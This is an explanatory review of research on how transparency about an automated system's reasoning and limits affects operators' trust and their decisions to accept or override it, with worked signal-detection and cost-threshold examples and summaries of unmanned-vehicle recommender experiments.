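# Transparency, trust and override: how knowing an autonomous system's limits affects when operators intervene

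## What do trust, transparency and override mean here?

People supervise much of the work that automated systems do. A crew watches while an autopilot holds a course, a radiologist checks the areas that software marks as suspicious on a mammogram, and someone at a screen follows unmanned vehicles as they scout routes. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and the person in it the operator. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to leave the system alone or step in. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have spent more than forty years on what helps operators choose well. One popular answer is transparency, which means showing operators how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail. The idea is that operators will then trust the system as much as it deserves and step in when they should.

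Suppose an operator is in charge of one unmanned ground vehicle, whose software picks the route, steers, and marks possible threats, and is usually but not always right. If the operator rejects the proposed route and picks another, that is an *override*, which means rejecting the system's output or replacing its action with one's own. *Intervention* is broader and covers any step into a running process, such as stopping the vehicle or correcting its course halfway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates intervention from monitoring, which is noticing that something needs correcting. An operator can fail at either one, by not realizing that it is time to press a working stop button, or by seeing the problem but lacking the means or skill to fix it.

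### What automation leaves for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this job is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is usually left to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

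Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with a few well-judged moves. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set the process swinging, then struggle to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Operators also tend to be called in when something unusual is wrong, which demands more skill than average.

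Monitoring may be harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. And if the computer got the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then the person cannot check each of its decisions in real time, and can only judge in general terms whether they look acceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

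Bainbridge's paper is an argument backed by scattered studies, mostly from process industries, so it does not establish how large any of these effects are in a car or a hospital. But two of its points anticipate the debate about transparency. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge wanted systems to fail obviously. She also argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way to run the plant.

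### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Operators who cannot check everything need another way to decide what to let through, and according to much of the literature, they use trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which most later work builds, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows, either accepting the output or leaving the system in control.

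Trust needs to be distinguished from reliance because other factors also affect whether an operator uses a system. An operator may trust the route planner but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own driving also affect the decision. A trust questionnaire is therefore at best partial evidence about behaviour, and trust ratings and compliance diverge in some experiments on telling operators about a system's weaknesses. Researchers have often blurred the distinction. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user follows the AI's prediction. A study that infers trust from acceptance cannot test whether trust causes acceptance.

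What should trust rest on? Lee and See name three grounds.

- *Performance* is what the system does, now and in the past. The vehicle has picked a passable route on 190 of its last 200 runs.
- *Process* is how it does it, and whether the method suits the situation. The software judges the ground from camera images.
- *Purpose* is why somebody built it, and whether the present use falls within what the designers intended. They meant it for dry roads.

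These grounds support different inferences. A record of 190 successes in 200 runs is weak evidence about a flooded track if all the runs took place in a dry month. Someone who knows that the software relies on camera images can suspect that it might mistake brown water for a dirt road, even without having seen it fail. The best reason to expect explanations of a system's workings to help is that, in principle, they let an operator predict failures that are not yet in the track record. People do not always start from the track record. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators had read a description of what the automation was for, and had a high level of faith in it before they had any experience of how it performed.

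Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. If the vehicle chooses well 80 per cent of the time, an operator who thinks it practically infallible overtrusts it, and one who thinks it no better than a coin toss distrusts it. Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability. If three versions of the software choose well 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the time and the operator rates them all "fairly good", resolution is poor because a large difference in capability has produced almost no difference in trust. *Specificity* is whether the operator trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the steering but doubts the threat detector. If temporal specificity is also high, the operator's trust drops when fog comes in and recovers when it lifts.

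For override decisions, specificity seems to deserve more attention than calibration alone. An operator who knows that the vehicle is right 80 times in 100 has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but still does not know which 20 decisions to reject.

Calibration also requires somebody to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol illustrate the difficulty with a hiker who follows an AI tool's correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter on it in a storm, and gets hurt. There is a definite shortest path, but which path the hiker should have taken depends on goals that nobody gave the tool. Most experiments on transparency avoid this problem by using tasks in which the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong.

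### Misuse and disuse

Mismatched trust leads operators into one of two errors, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Much misuse stems from *automation bias*, the tendency to favour automated output over evidence that contradicts it.

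Both errors have causes beyond the operator. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers did not account for how rare faults are. If an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of normal hours, and a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for every real one, and ignoring the alarm starts to look sensible. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who remain. They argue that abuse, which is also what Bainbridge complains about, promotes both misuse and disuse.

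### Three kinds of transparency

Experimenters have called quite different things "transparency", and some of the apparent disagreement between their findings may start there.

A *rationale display* shows the reasons behind a particular output. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students chose between two unmanned vehicles for a mission with help from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. In the high-transparency condition, bar graphs showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and discoverability, and which environmental factors, such as rain, it had taken into account. If it had overlooked a factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

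A *confidence signal* is the system's own estimate, in each case, of how likely it is to be right. In the same experiment, some participants also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had been trained to read as a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right. Tatasciore and colleagues treat this as separate from transparency because a probability doesn't show how the system works and people are known to handle probabilities badly.

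*Limitation disclosure* means telling people, before they use a system, where, why or how often it fails. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which Kunar, Montana and Watson asked more than 600 people to look for cancer in mammograms with a computer aid. In the "transparent" condition, the researchers told participants that the aid was accurate on 33, 66 or 83 per cent of trials, but nothing about how it worked.

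Each kind of information helps operators differently. They can use a rationale to check the output in front of them, and a low confidence signal to help decide which outputs to check. A disclosed error rate ("wrong one time in four") can justify more caution in general, but it does not show which cases need it. A disclosed weakness ("misjudges flooded ground") identifies such cases, provided the operator can recognise flooded ground.

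The most widely used scheme for sorting this information is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from a theory of situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on, which runs from perceiving the elements of a scene, through understanding them, to projecting what happens next. Their three levels follow that order:

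- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and its proposed action. The vehicle is at the crossroads and intends to go left.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The left road is longer, but the bridge on the right cannot bear the weight.
- Level 3 adds its projection of the outcome, with the chance of success and the uncertainty. It expects to arrive in twelve minutes and puts the odds of a clear run at 85 per cent.

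An interface need not show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, and they expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen. Rationale displays fit level 2, and confidence signals overlap with level 3. Limitation disclosure doesn't clearly fit any level. Level 2 covers the constraints included in the system's planning, but the failures that most need an override often come from something the planning omits.

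Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a system is unreliable, an operator who sees more of it should trust it less. Higher trust after an explanation is therefore not by itself evidence of success. In their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) applied this rule by excluding studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no measure of what the system could actually do. Of more than 1,000 papers, 96 met their criteria. None of these contained a field study, so the survey's evidence on calibration comes from laboratories and online panels.

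### Counting good and bad overrides

Because trust ratings cannot show whether transparency works, researchers usually use a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks where people must tell a signal from noise. Each system output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues call accepting a right output a *hit* and overriding it a *miss*, which amounts to disuse. They call overriding a wrong output a *correct rejection* and accepting it a *false alarm*, which amounts to misuse. They also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong output but enters a correction that is also wrong.

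Two rates summarise the results. The *hit rate* is the share of right outputs that the operator accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides. The theory then splits performance into two parts. Picture the operator forming an impression, for every output, of how right it looks. Right outputs look better on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap like two bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks, or how well the operator can tell right from wrong. *Response bias*, written c, is where the operator draws the line between accepting and rejecting. With H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong outputs accepted (one minus the correct rejection rate), the standard formulas are

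d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard reference for such calculations. In this labelling a negative c means that the operator leans towards agreeing with the system.

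The following invented figures show why the split is useful. The vehicle makes 100 route decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the operator uses one of three displays.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Good decisions in total (of 100) | 76 | 88 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
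| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.12 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.70 | −1.08 |

Switching from display A to display B raises total accuracy by twelve points, but the operator catches exactly as many errors as before. The whole gain comes from accepting good routes that the operator previously rejected. Sensitivity also rises, so even a higher d′ does not show that people have become better at stopping a failing system. Switching from A to C is more worrying, because accuracy rises by six points while the operator catches half as many errors. Sensitivity barely changes, but the operator accepts routes more readily. An operator who accepted every route without looking would score 80, which is higher than the careful operator's score with display A.

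*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism: evaluations that report accuracy and agreement with the AI cannot show whether a design has shifted the threshold at which people accept evidence. Whether such a shift does harm depends on how often the system fails and how serious each kind of mistake is, which the next section covers. Display C may be an improvement on A if a wrong route means a short detour, but not if it means a minefield.

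Published figures are easy to misread for two reasons. First, some papers count a caught error as the hit, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does in its proposal for testing how well people check AI-assisted work. This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c. Second, good systems make few errors, so the correct rejection rate is often based on only a few cases. With 20 wrong outputs, one extra catch raises it by five percentage points. When an operator catches all of the errors or none, z becomes infinite, and researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before they can calculate d′ or c.

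### The claim as a chain

Chen and colleagues argue for transparency in three steps. Information on the interface helps the operator understand the system and its reliability, that understanding calibrates trust, and calibrated trust leads the operator to decide correctly when to use the system and when to override it. They expect both misuse and disuse to fall as a result, so in the table the hit rate and the correct rejection rate should both rise.

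Each step from transparency to trust to override can fail separately. Operators may not read the display, or may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. They may understand the system's weakness but trust it as much as before; Lee and See warned that making information available will not by itself ensure appropriate trust. Or their trust may be appropriate, but they may still accept a bad output because they are busy or doubt that they could do better themselves.

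An override must also come in time, which the table does not show. When a recommender pauses for an answer, an override is either right or wrong. But the operator of a moving vehicle has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and regain control before the damage is done, with the faded skills and missing warm-up that Bainbridge described. For a running process, the claim therefore predicts more than an increase in correct rejections. Operators who know the system's limits should also step in earlier when those limits are close, and less often when they are not.

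## When should an operator override the system?

Hit rates and correct rejection rates describe what operators did. Judging whether they did well also requires knowing how likely the system was to be wrong in each case and how serious each kind of mistake would have been.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong. Let Cn be the cost of a needless override, and Cm the cost of letting an error stand when an override would have fixed it. An operator who accepts the output loses Cm if it is wrong, so accepting costs p × Cm on average. An operator who overrides loses Cn if the output was right, so overriding costs (1 − p) × Cn on average. Overriding is therefore the better choice when

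p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cn

which rearranges to

p > Cn / (Cn + Cm)

Suppose that replanning a good route wastes six minutes of the unmanned vehicle operator's time. If a bad route just means a four-minute detour, the operator should reject a route only when the chance that it is bad exceeds 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. If a bad route leads over a mine, and losing the vehicle is as bad as losing 6,000 minutes, that threshold drops to 6/6,006, or about one in a thousand. A planner that is right 99 times out of 100 has an error rate about ten times higher than that, so an operator in mined country who knows only the average should reject every route. Extra information then helps mainly by showing which routes are safe enough to accept.

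When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives the same threshold for a classifier when the only goal is accuracy. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) applied similar reasoning to designers' earlier decision about whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their criterion requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure.

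Whether display A or C is better in the table of invented figures above also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With C, operators accept 12 more good routes but miss 6 more errors, so C is better only if a missed error does less than twice as much harm as a needless override. A general tendency to accept the vehicle's choices is more useful when failures are rarer. If the vehicle chose badly 5 times in 100 instead of 20, and the hit rate and correct rejection rate stayed the same, C would be better as long as a missed error did less than nine and a half times as much harm as a needless override.

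Real decisions can also depend on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges with the PSA, a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Here, a false positive means treating a defendant as a risk when they would have caused no trouble. For failure to appear in court, the data supported preferring judges alone to the score alone if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. So someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad would have grounds to prefer judges for new violent crime, but not for failure to appear.

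An operator's incentives may differ from the organisation's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI's recommendation when confidence in their own answer falls below a cutoff. If an evaluator can see how often workers rely on the AI and marks them down for it, the cutoff falls, and workers reject advice that would have made them more accurate. If the evaluator rewards reliance, workers accept advice that makes them less accurate. An operator whose boss queries every manual intervention probably has a similar incentive to let errors stand, and knowing the system better would not remove that incentive.

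### What it is worth to know where the limits lie

The threshold above assumes that an override fixes the error, but operators make mistakes too. Suppose the operator must choose between two routes, only one of which is right, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. An adviser recommends the right route 90 per cent of the time on dry ground and 60 per cent on wet ground. Half the cases are on each, so the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time overall. When deciding alone, the operator is right 83 per cent of the time on either kind of ground.

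Always accepting the advice gives 75 per cent accuracy, and always deciding alone gives 83 per cent. Accepting the advice on dry ground and deciding alone on wet ground gives (90 + 83)/2, or 86.5 per cent. An operator who knows only the adviser's average accuracy should never rely on it, and so would reject good advice on every dry day even with trust perfectly calibrated to that average.

The cost threshold gives the same answer if it includes the operator's own errors. Overriding a right recommendation does harm only when the operator then picks the wrong route, which happens in 17 per cent of cases, and overriding a wrong one helps in the other 83 per cent. The threshold is therefore 17/(17 + 83), or 17 per cent, so the operator should decide alone whenever the adviser is more likely to be wrong than they are. The adviser's error rate is below this threshold on dry ground (10 per cent)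 but above it on wet ground (40 per cent) and on average (25 per cent).

If the operator alone is right only 55 per cent of the time, the adviser does better even on wet ground, so the operator should always accept its advice, and learning about its weakness on wet ground changes nothing. An operator who is right 95 per cent of the time should always ignore the adviser. Knowing the adviser's limits improves decisions only if the operator's own accuracy falls between the adviser's best and worst accuracy.

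| Operator's accuracy alone | Best result knowing only the average | Best result knowing accuracy on dry and wet ground | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 65% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| 83% | 83% | 86.5% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The gain is largest when operator and adviser are equally good on average, because that is when the average gives the least guidance.

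An operator who is right 83 per cent of the time gains from accepting the advice on dry ground because they spoil fewer good recommendations, even though they catch fewer errors. Out of 100 recommendations, 25 are wrong. If the operator is equally accurate whether or not the adviser has erred, deciding alone every time corrects about 21 of these errors and spoils about 13 good recommendations. Accepting the advice on dry ground leaves the five errors there uncorrected, so the operator corrects only about 17 but spoils only about 5 good recommendations. Total accuracy rises while the correct rejection rate falls. For an operator who used to accept everything, the same policy raises the correct rejection rate from zero to about 66 per cent. Participants in an experiment on limitation disclosure may therefore catch more or fewer errors, depending on what they did before, and either result can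 be an improvement.

How often people rely on a system is a poor guide to whether they rely on it in the right cases. In this example, an operator who accepts half of the recommendations scores 86.5 per cent if these are the dry cases, 79 if they are a random half, and 71.5 if they are the wet ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Joint accuracy can then be 100 per cent or 33.3 per cent, depending on which third they override.

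*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between relying on an AI in the wrong cases and relying on it too much or too little overall. It compares participants with a simulated rational decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice exactly as often as they did, but in the cases where the advice has the largest expected advantage over the human's own answer. If the simulated decision-maker scores much better, the participants relied on the AI in the wrong cases. If a rational decision-maker who is free to choose how often to accept the advice scores better still, the additional gap comes from the participants relying on the AI too much or too little overall. Transparency about the system's limits should mainly reduce the loss from choosing the wrong cases.

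Operators deciding whether to accept a system's advice should compare its accuracy with their own. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time should take advice that is right 60 per cent of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wickens and Dixon for a common rule of thumb that people may do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. That may describe typical behaviour, but it cannot be a general standard for when to accept advice.

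### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that the operator knows the probabilities. A real operator might have seen the adviser succeed on 18 of 20 dry runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 70 to 99 per cent. That range includes the operator's own 83 per cent, so the operator cannot tell from the dry runs alone which of them is more reliable. A confidence signal could in principle give the operator a probability for each case, and later experiments tested whether operators act on such signals.

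Operators are also unlikely to be equally accurate in both halves. Fog that obscures a camera's view also obscures it for a person watching the feed. If the operator's accuracy on wet ground fell from 83 to 58 per cent, accepting the adviser's 60 per cent would be slightly better, even though the adviser is at its worst there. Bainbridge's account of takeovers suggests that this is common. Operators can also be at their best where the software is at its worst, for example if they can recognise a flooded road at a glance. Knowing the software's limits then helps more than the table shows. Designers who disclose a weakness should therefore also find out how well operators do in the same conditions.

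Finally, the operator in the example either follows the advice or ignores it, but they could also combine it with what they see for themselves. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who combines the two correctly always improves on the AI alone, however good the AI becomes. But an operator who judges the road from the same camera image as the software may treat their agreement as two independent opinions. This error is called correlation neglect. When the person makes it, an AI beyond some level of capability does better alone than with the person's help. If their information overlaps severely, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person.

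### Checking costs something too

An operator can check before accepting or overriding the system's decision. A check that settles the question is worth making only if it costs less than the expected loss from the best decision without it, which is the smaller of p × Cm and (1 − p) × Cn. Suppose one product in 400 leaves a factory line with a fault that the software missed, and each such fault costs the company £2. Leaving a product unchecked then costs half a penny on average, so a one-penny inspection would cost more than it saves.

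An operator who lets an error through without checking may have made a reasonable choice rather than misused the system. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) draws on Moray's earlier work to argue that nobody can tell whether people rely too much on a system without first defining how much checking would be optimal. It questions whether inspectors should spend much time looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed. People also skip checks for other reasons, so an unchecked error does not show that the operator weighed whether checking was worth the time.

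Checking a decision helps most when accepting and overriding it are almost equally good choices. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* is to review the cases whose probability is closest to one half. If one kind of error is more harmful, the operator should instead review cases near the probability at which accepting and overriding are equally good. For the minefield, those are routes with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

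Redoing a system's work is the most laborious way to check it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task personally, which reduces utility even if the answer is right. In one example, the user never makes mistakes but loses half a unit of utility for each task they solve. If a right answer is worth one unit and a mistake minus one, solving always yields half a unit, and accepting yields more on average once the recommendation is over 75 per cent likely to be right. An operator who never makes mistakes should therefore sometimes accept a recommendation that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

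### The time budget

None of this helps if the operator acts too late. In a running process, a warning is useful only if

time from warning to harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and an alarm sounds 60 metres, or six seconds, before a washed-out crossing. An operator busy with another screen might take two seconds to look up, four to work out what is wrong, and three to send the command and stop the vehicle. That is nine seconds, so the alarm would have had to sound at least 90 metres before the crossing.

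Knowing the system's limits can help the operator do some of this work earlier. An operator who knows that the software misreads water, and sees on the map that the route reaches a ford in 500 metres, has 50 seconds in which to start watching. By the time the vehicle gets close, the operator needs only the three seconds for acting. This seems to be the best reason to expect disclosure to improve the timing of interventions, but it applies only to limits that the operator can anticipate. Disclosure would not help with a sensor that fails without warning on a clear day.

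More time does not guarantee that operators will notice a fault. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* missed one for a whole day. How long people need also depends on their experience of the system. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake. An alarm designed to sound earlier will usually give more false alarms, so slower reactions may use up some of the time it gains.

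While there is time to spare, the operator can wait for better evidence before stepping in. Once the remaining time equals the time needed to act, waiting means accepting what the system does, so the operator has to apply the cost threshold to what they know by then. If even the fastest realistic reaction is too slow, knowing the system's limits helps only in deciding beforehand whether to use it in that situation. Designers can also give the machine the final decision in such moments. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered this necessary for safety, but thought it was not obvious that people would accept it.

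### What operators compare: trust and self-confidence

In the worked example, whether to rely on the system depends on how its accuracy compares with the operator's own. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found a similar pattern in operators' behaviour. In their experiments, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with intermittent faults and could switch its controllers between automatic and manual operation. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. Operators with the same level of trust could therefore choose differently, depending on their self-confidence.

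Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on operators' use of automatic controllers. A statistical model built on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of three controllers, and a further experiment with different faults supported it. Comparing trust with self-confidence does not explain all of this fit. Operators' previous way of running the plant also predicted what they did next, and some simply preferred manual or automatic control. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

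*Understanding Is Key*, a later analysis of trust in a real automation system, recounts that participants in the pasteurisation studies used automation despite its low reliability when they could not manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults. The operator who is right 55 per cent of the time should do the same. An experimenter who recorded only the system's error rate might have called their reliance misuse.

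Operators switched modes less smoothly than the ideal rule prescribes. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models an operator's preference as trust minus self-confidence, with the operator changing modes only once the difference passes a threshold. Gao and Lee fitted the model to an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. Participants mostly spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance across four conditions. Because Gao and Lee tuned the model's parameters on the same data, this fit is weaker support than a successful prediction of new data would be.

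If the model is right, an operator keeps using a deteriorating system for a while after manual control has become the better choice, because trust takes time to fall and the operator takes over only once it has fallen far enough. The delay may vary a lot between people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, followed 51 people supervising a simulated robot swarm as it searched for survivors. They classed about a third as quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and about 8 per cent as the reverse.

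Better information seems to shorten the delay. In the orange juice experiment, some participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the informative sound calibrated their trust better and adjusted it faster when the automation developed faults. The sound didn't explain how the controllers worked, so the result supports giving operators information about the current state, but isn't evidence for displays that explain the automation's reasoning.

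An operator who takes over may also stop getting information about the automation. An air traffic controller who ignores a radar can still see it, but an operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller can't see whether it has recovered. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators who got no information about the automation while it was off kept manual control longer after the automation had become the better choice. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments and not in others. An operator who knows that a fault occurs only in certain conditions has a reason to switch this kind of system back on when those conditions change, even without having seen it work again.

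It is unclear how far these results generalise. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, a replication database entry, reports that a 2021 attempt to replicate a related pasteuriser experiment by Muir and Moray found inconsistent patterns. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The aviators' trust ratings, which many transparency studies measure, did not predict how much they used the automation. They followed the system's prompts more when workload was high, and turned on the automation on their own initiative more often for tracking and resource management than for other tasks. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Its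 questionnaires also did not cover the aviators' confidence in doing the tasks by hand, so it could not test whether the gap between trust and self-confidence better predicted their choices.

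## Does showing the system's reasoning help operators reject its errors?

Seeing a system's reasoning could in principle help operators catch errors that its track record would not reveal, because they can see the faulty step in the case at hand. Researchers have tested this mostly with simulated unmanned vehicles, in tasks where participants accept or reject a recommended plan. Participants who see the reasoning usually accept more of the good recommendations, but studies disagree on whether they also reject more of the bad ones. An early experiment by a team that included three developers of the SAT model found a large improvement. A longer series of experiments from one Australian laboratory has found almost none.

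### An adviser whose mistakes are on the screen

Tatasciore and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment so that the fuller display showed some sign of every wrong recommendation. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each, a map showed two vehicles and their routes to a search area, with figures for each vehicle's travel time, fuel consumption and discoverability. A panel gave the importance of each figure, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols on the routes marked conditions, such as rain, that would raise or lower a figure. Students had to allow for these conditions when working out which vehicle was better. The recommender, which was right 75 per cent of the time, recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or pick the other. Students then learned whether they and the recommender had been right.

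For half of the missions, students had the low-transparency display, a table showing how heavily the recommender had weighted each figure. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the recommender had rated better on each figure, and it included bar graphs of the recommender's scores. The graphs showed each condition's symbol with the amount the recommender had added or subtracted for it.

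Suppose that the first vehicle needs 30 minutes and the second 35, but rain on the first vehicle's route adds 10 minutes. The second vehicle is then faster, because the first now needs 40. A recommender that missed the rain would show a bar of 30 for the first vehicle, with no rain symbol above it. One that miscalculated the effect would show the symbol but add, say, 3 minutes instead of 10. In both cases a green border would mark the first vehicle as faster, and the student would discover the mistake only by comparing the graph with the map or with a list of alerts. Rejecting every recommendation that contained a mistake would not have worked either, because the recommender had made the same kinds of mistake in 10 per cent of the missions where it recommended the right vehicle.

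| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

(One summary table in the paper gives the two hit rates the other way round. This appears to be a slip, because the detailed table and the statistical tests both show the higher rate for the fuller display.)

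Over 100 missions, the fuller display produced about four more good decisions. Nearly all of these came from students accepting correct recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. They caught only 0.25 more errors, a difference well within chance. Sensitivity rose because students rejected fewer correct recommendations, and they also became more inclined to agree with the system. They still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations, although the evidence was on the screen and they had no other task. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, since their correct decisions took less than half the time allowed.

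The students' practice scores make this look worse. Before using the recommender, they completed 20 missions alone and got about 83 per cent right. Their overall accuracy was about the same with the low-transparency display, and between 86 and 87 per cent with the fuller one. A student who is right 83 per cent of the time alone should reject about 83 per cent of the wrong recommendations, if those missions are no harder than the rest. Even with the graphs, students rejected only 73 per cent. The comparison is rough, and early practice probably understates what they could do later. It suggests that the recommender led them to make some mistakes they would not have made alone, and that seeing its reasoning did little to prevent this.

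The fuller display increased both acceptance and trust. It also improved speed, workload and overall accuracy, but error detection stayed the same. An experiment that did not measure error detection separately would have missed this.

### The same task, repeated

Other experiments by the same group, at the University of Western Australia, show a similar pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), participants accepted 94 per cent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium transparency. The level of transparency made no overall difference to how many incorrect ones they rejected, although the experiment also varied the recommender's reliability.

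*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. Neither found a significant overall gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In the first, students accepted 92 per cent of right recommendations with the fuller display and 88 per cent without it. They also rejected slightly fewer wrong ones with the fuller display, but that difference could easily be chance. Each student saw only ten wrong recommendations per display.

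Individual experiments measure error detection imprecisely, so Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate, sensitivity, trust and the bias towards agreeing with the system, but not the correct rejection rate. It also made decisions faster and the work feel easier. This is the best available estimate for this task, but all six experiments used the same task or a very similar one, and the participants in the two newest were novices who were still improving when they finished.

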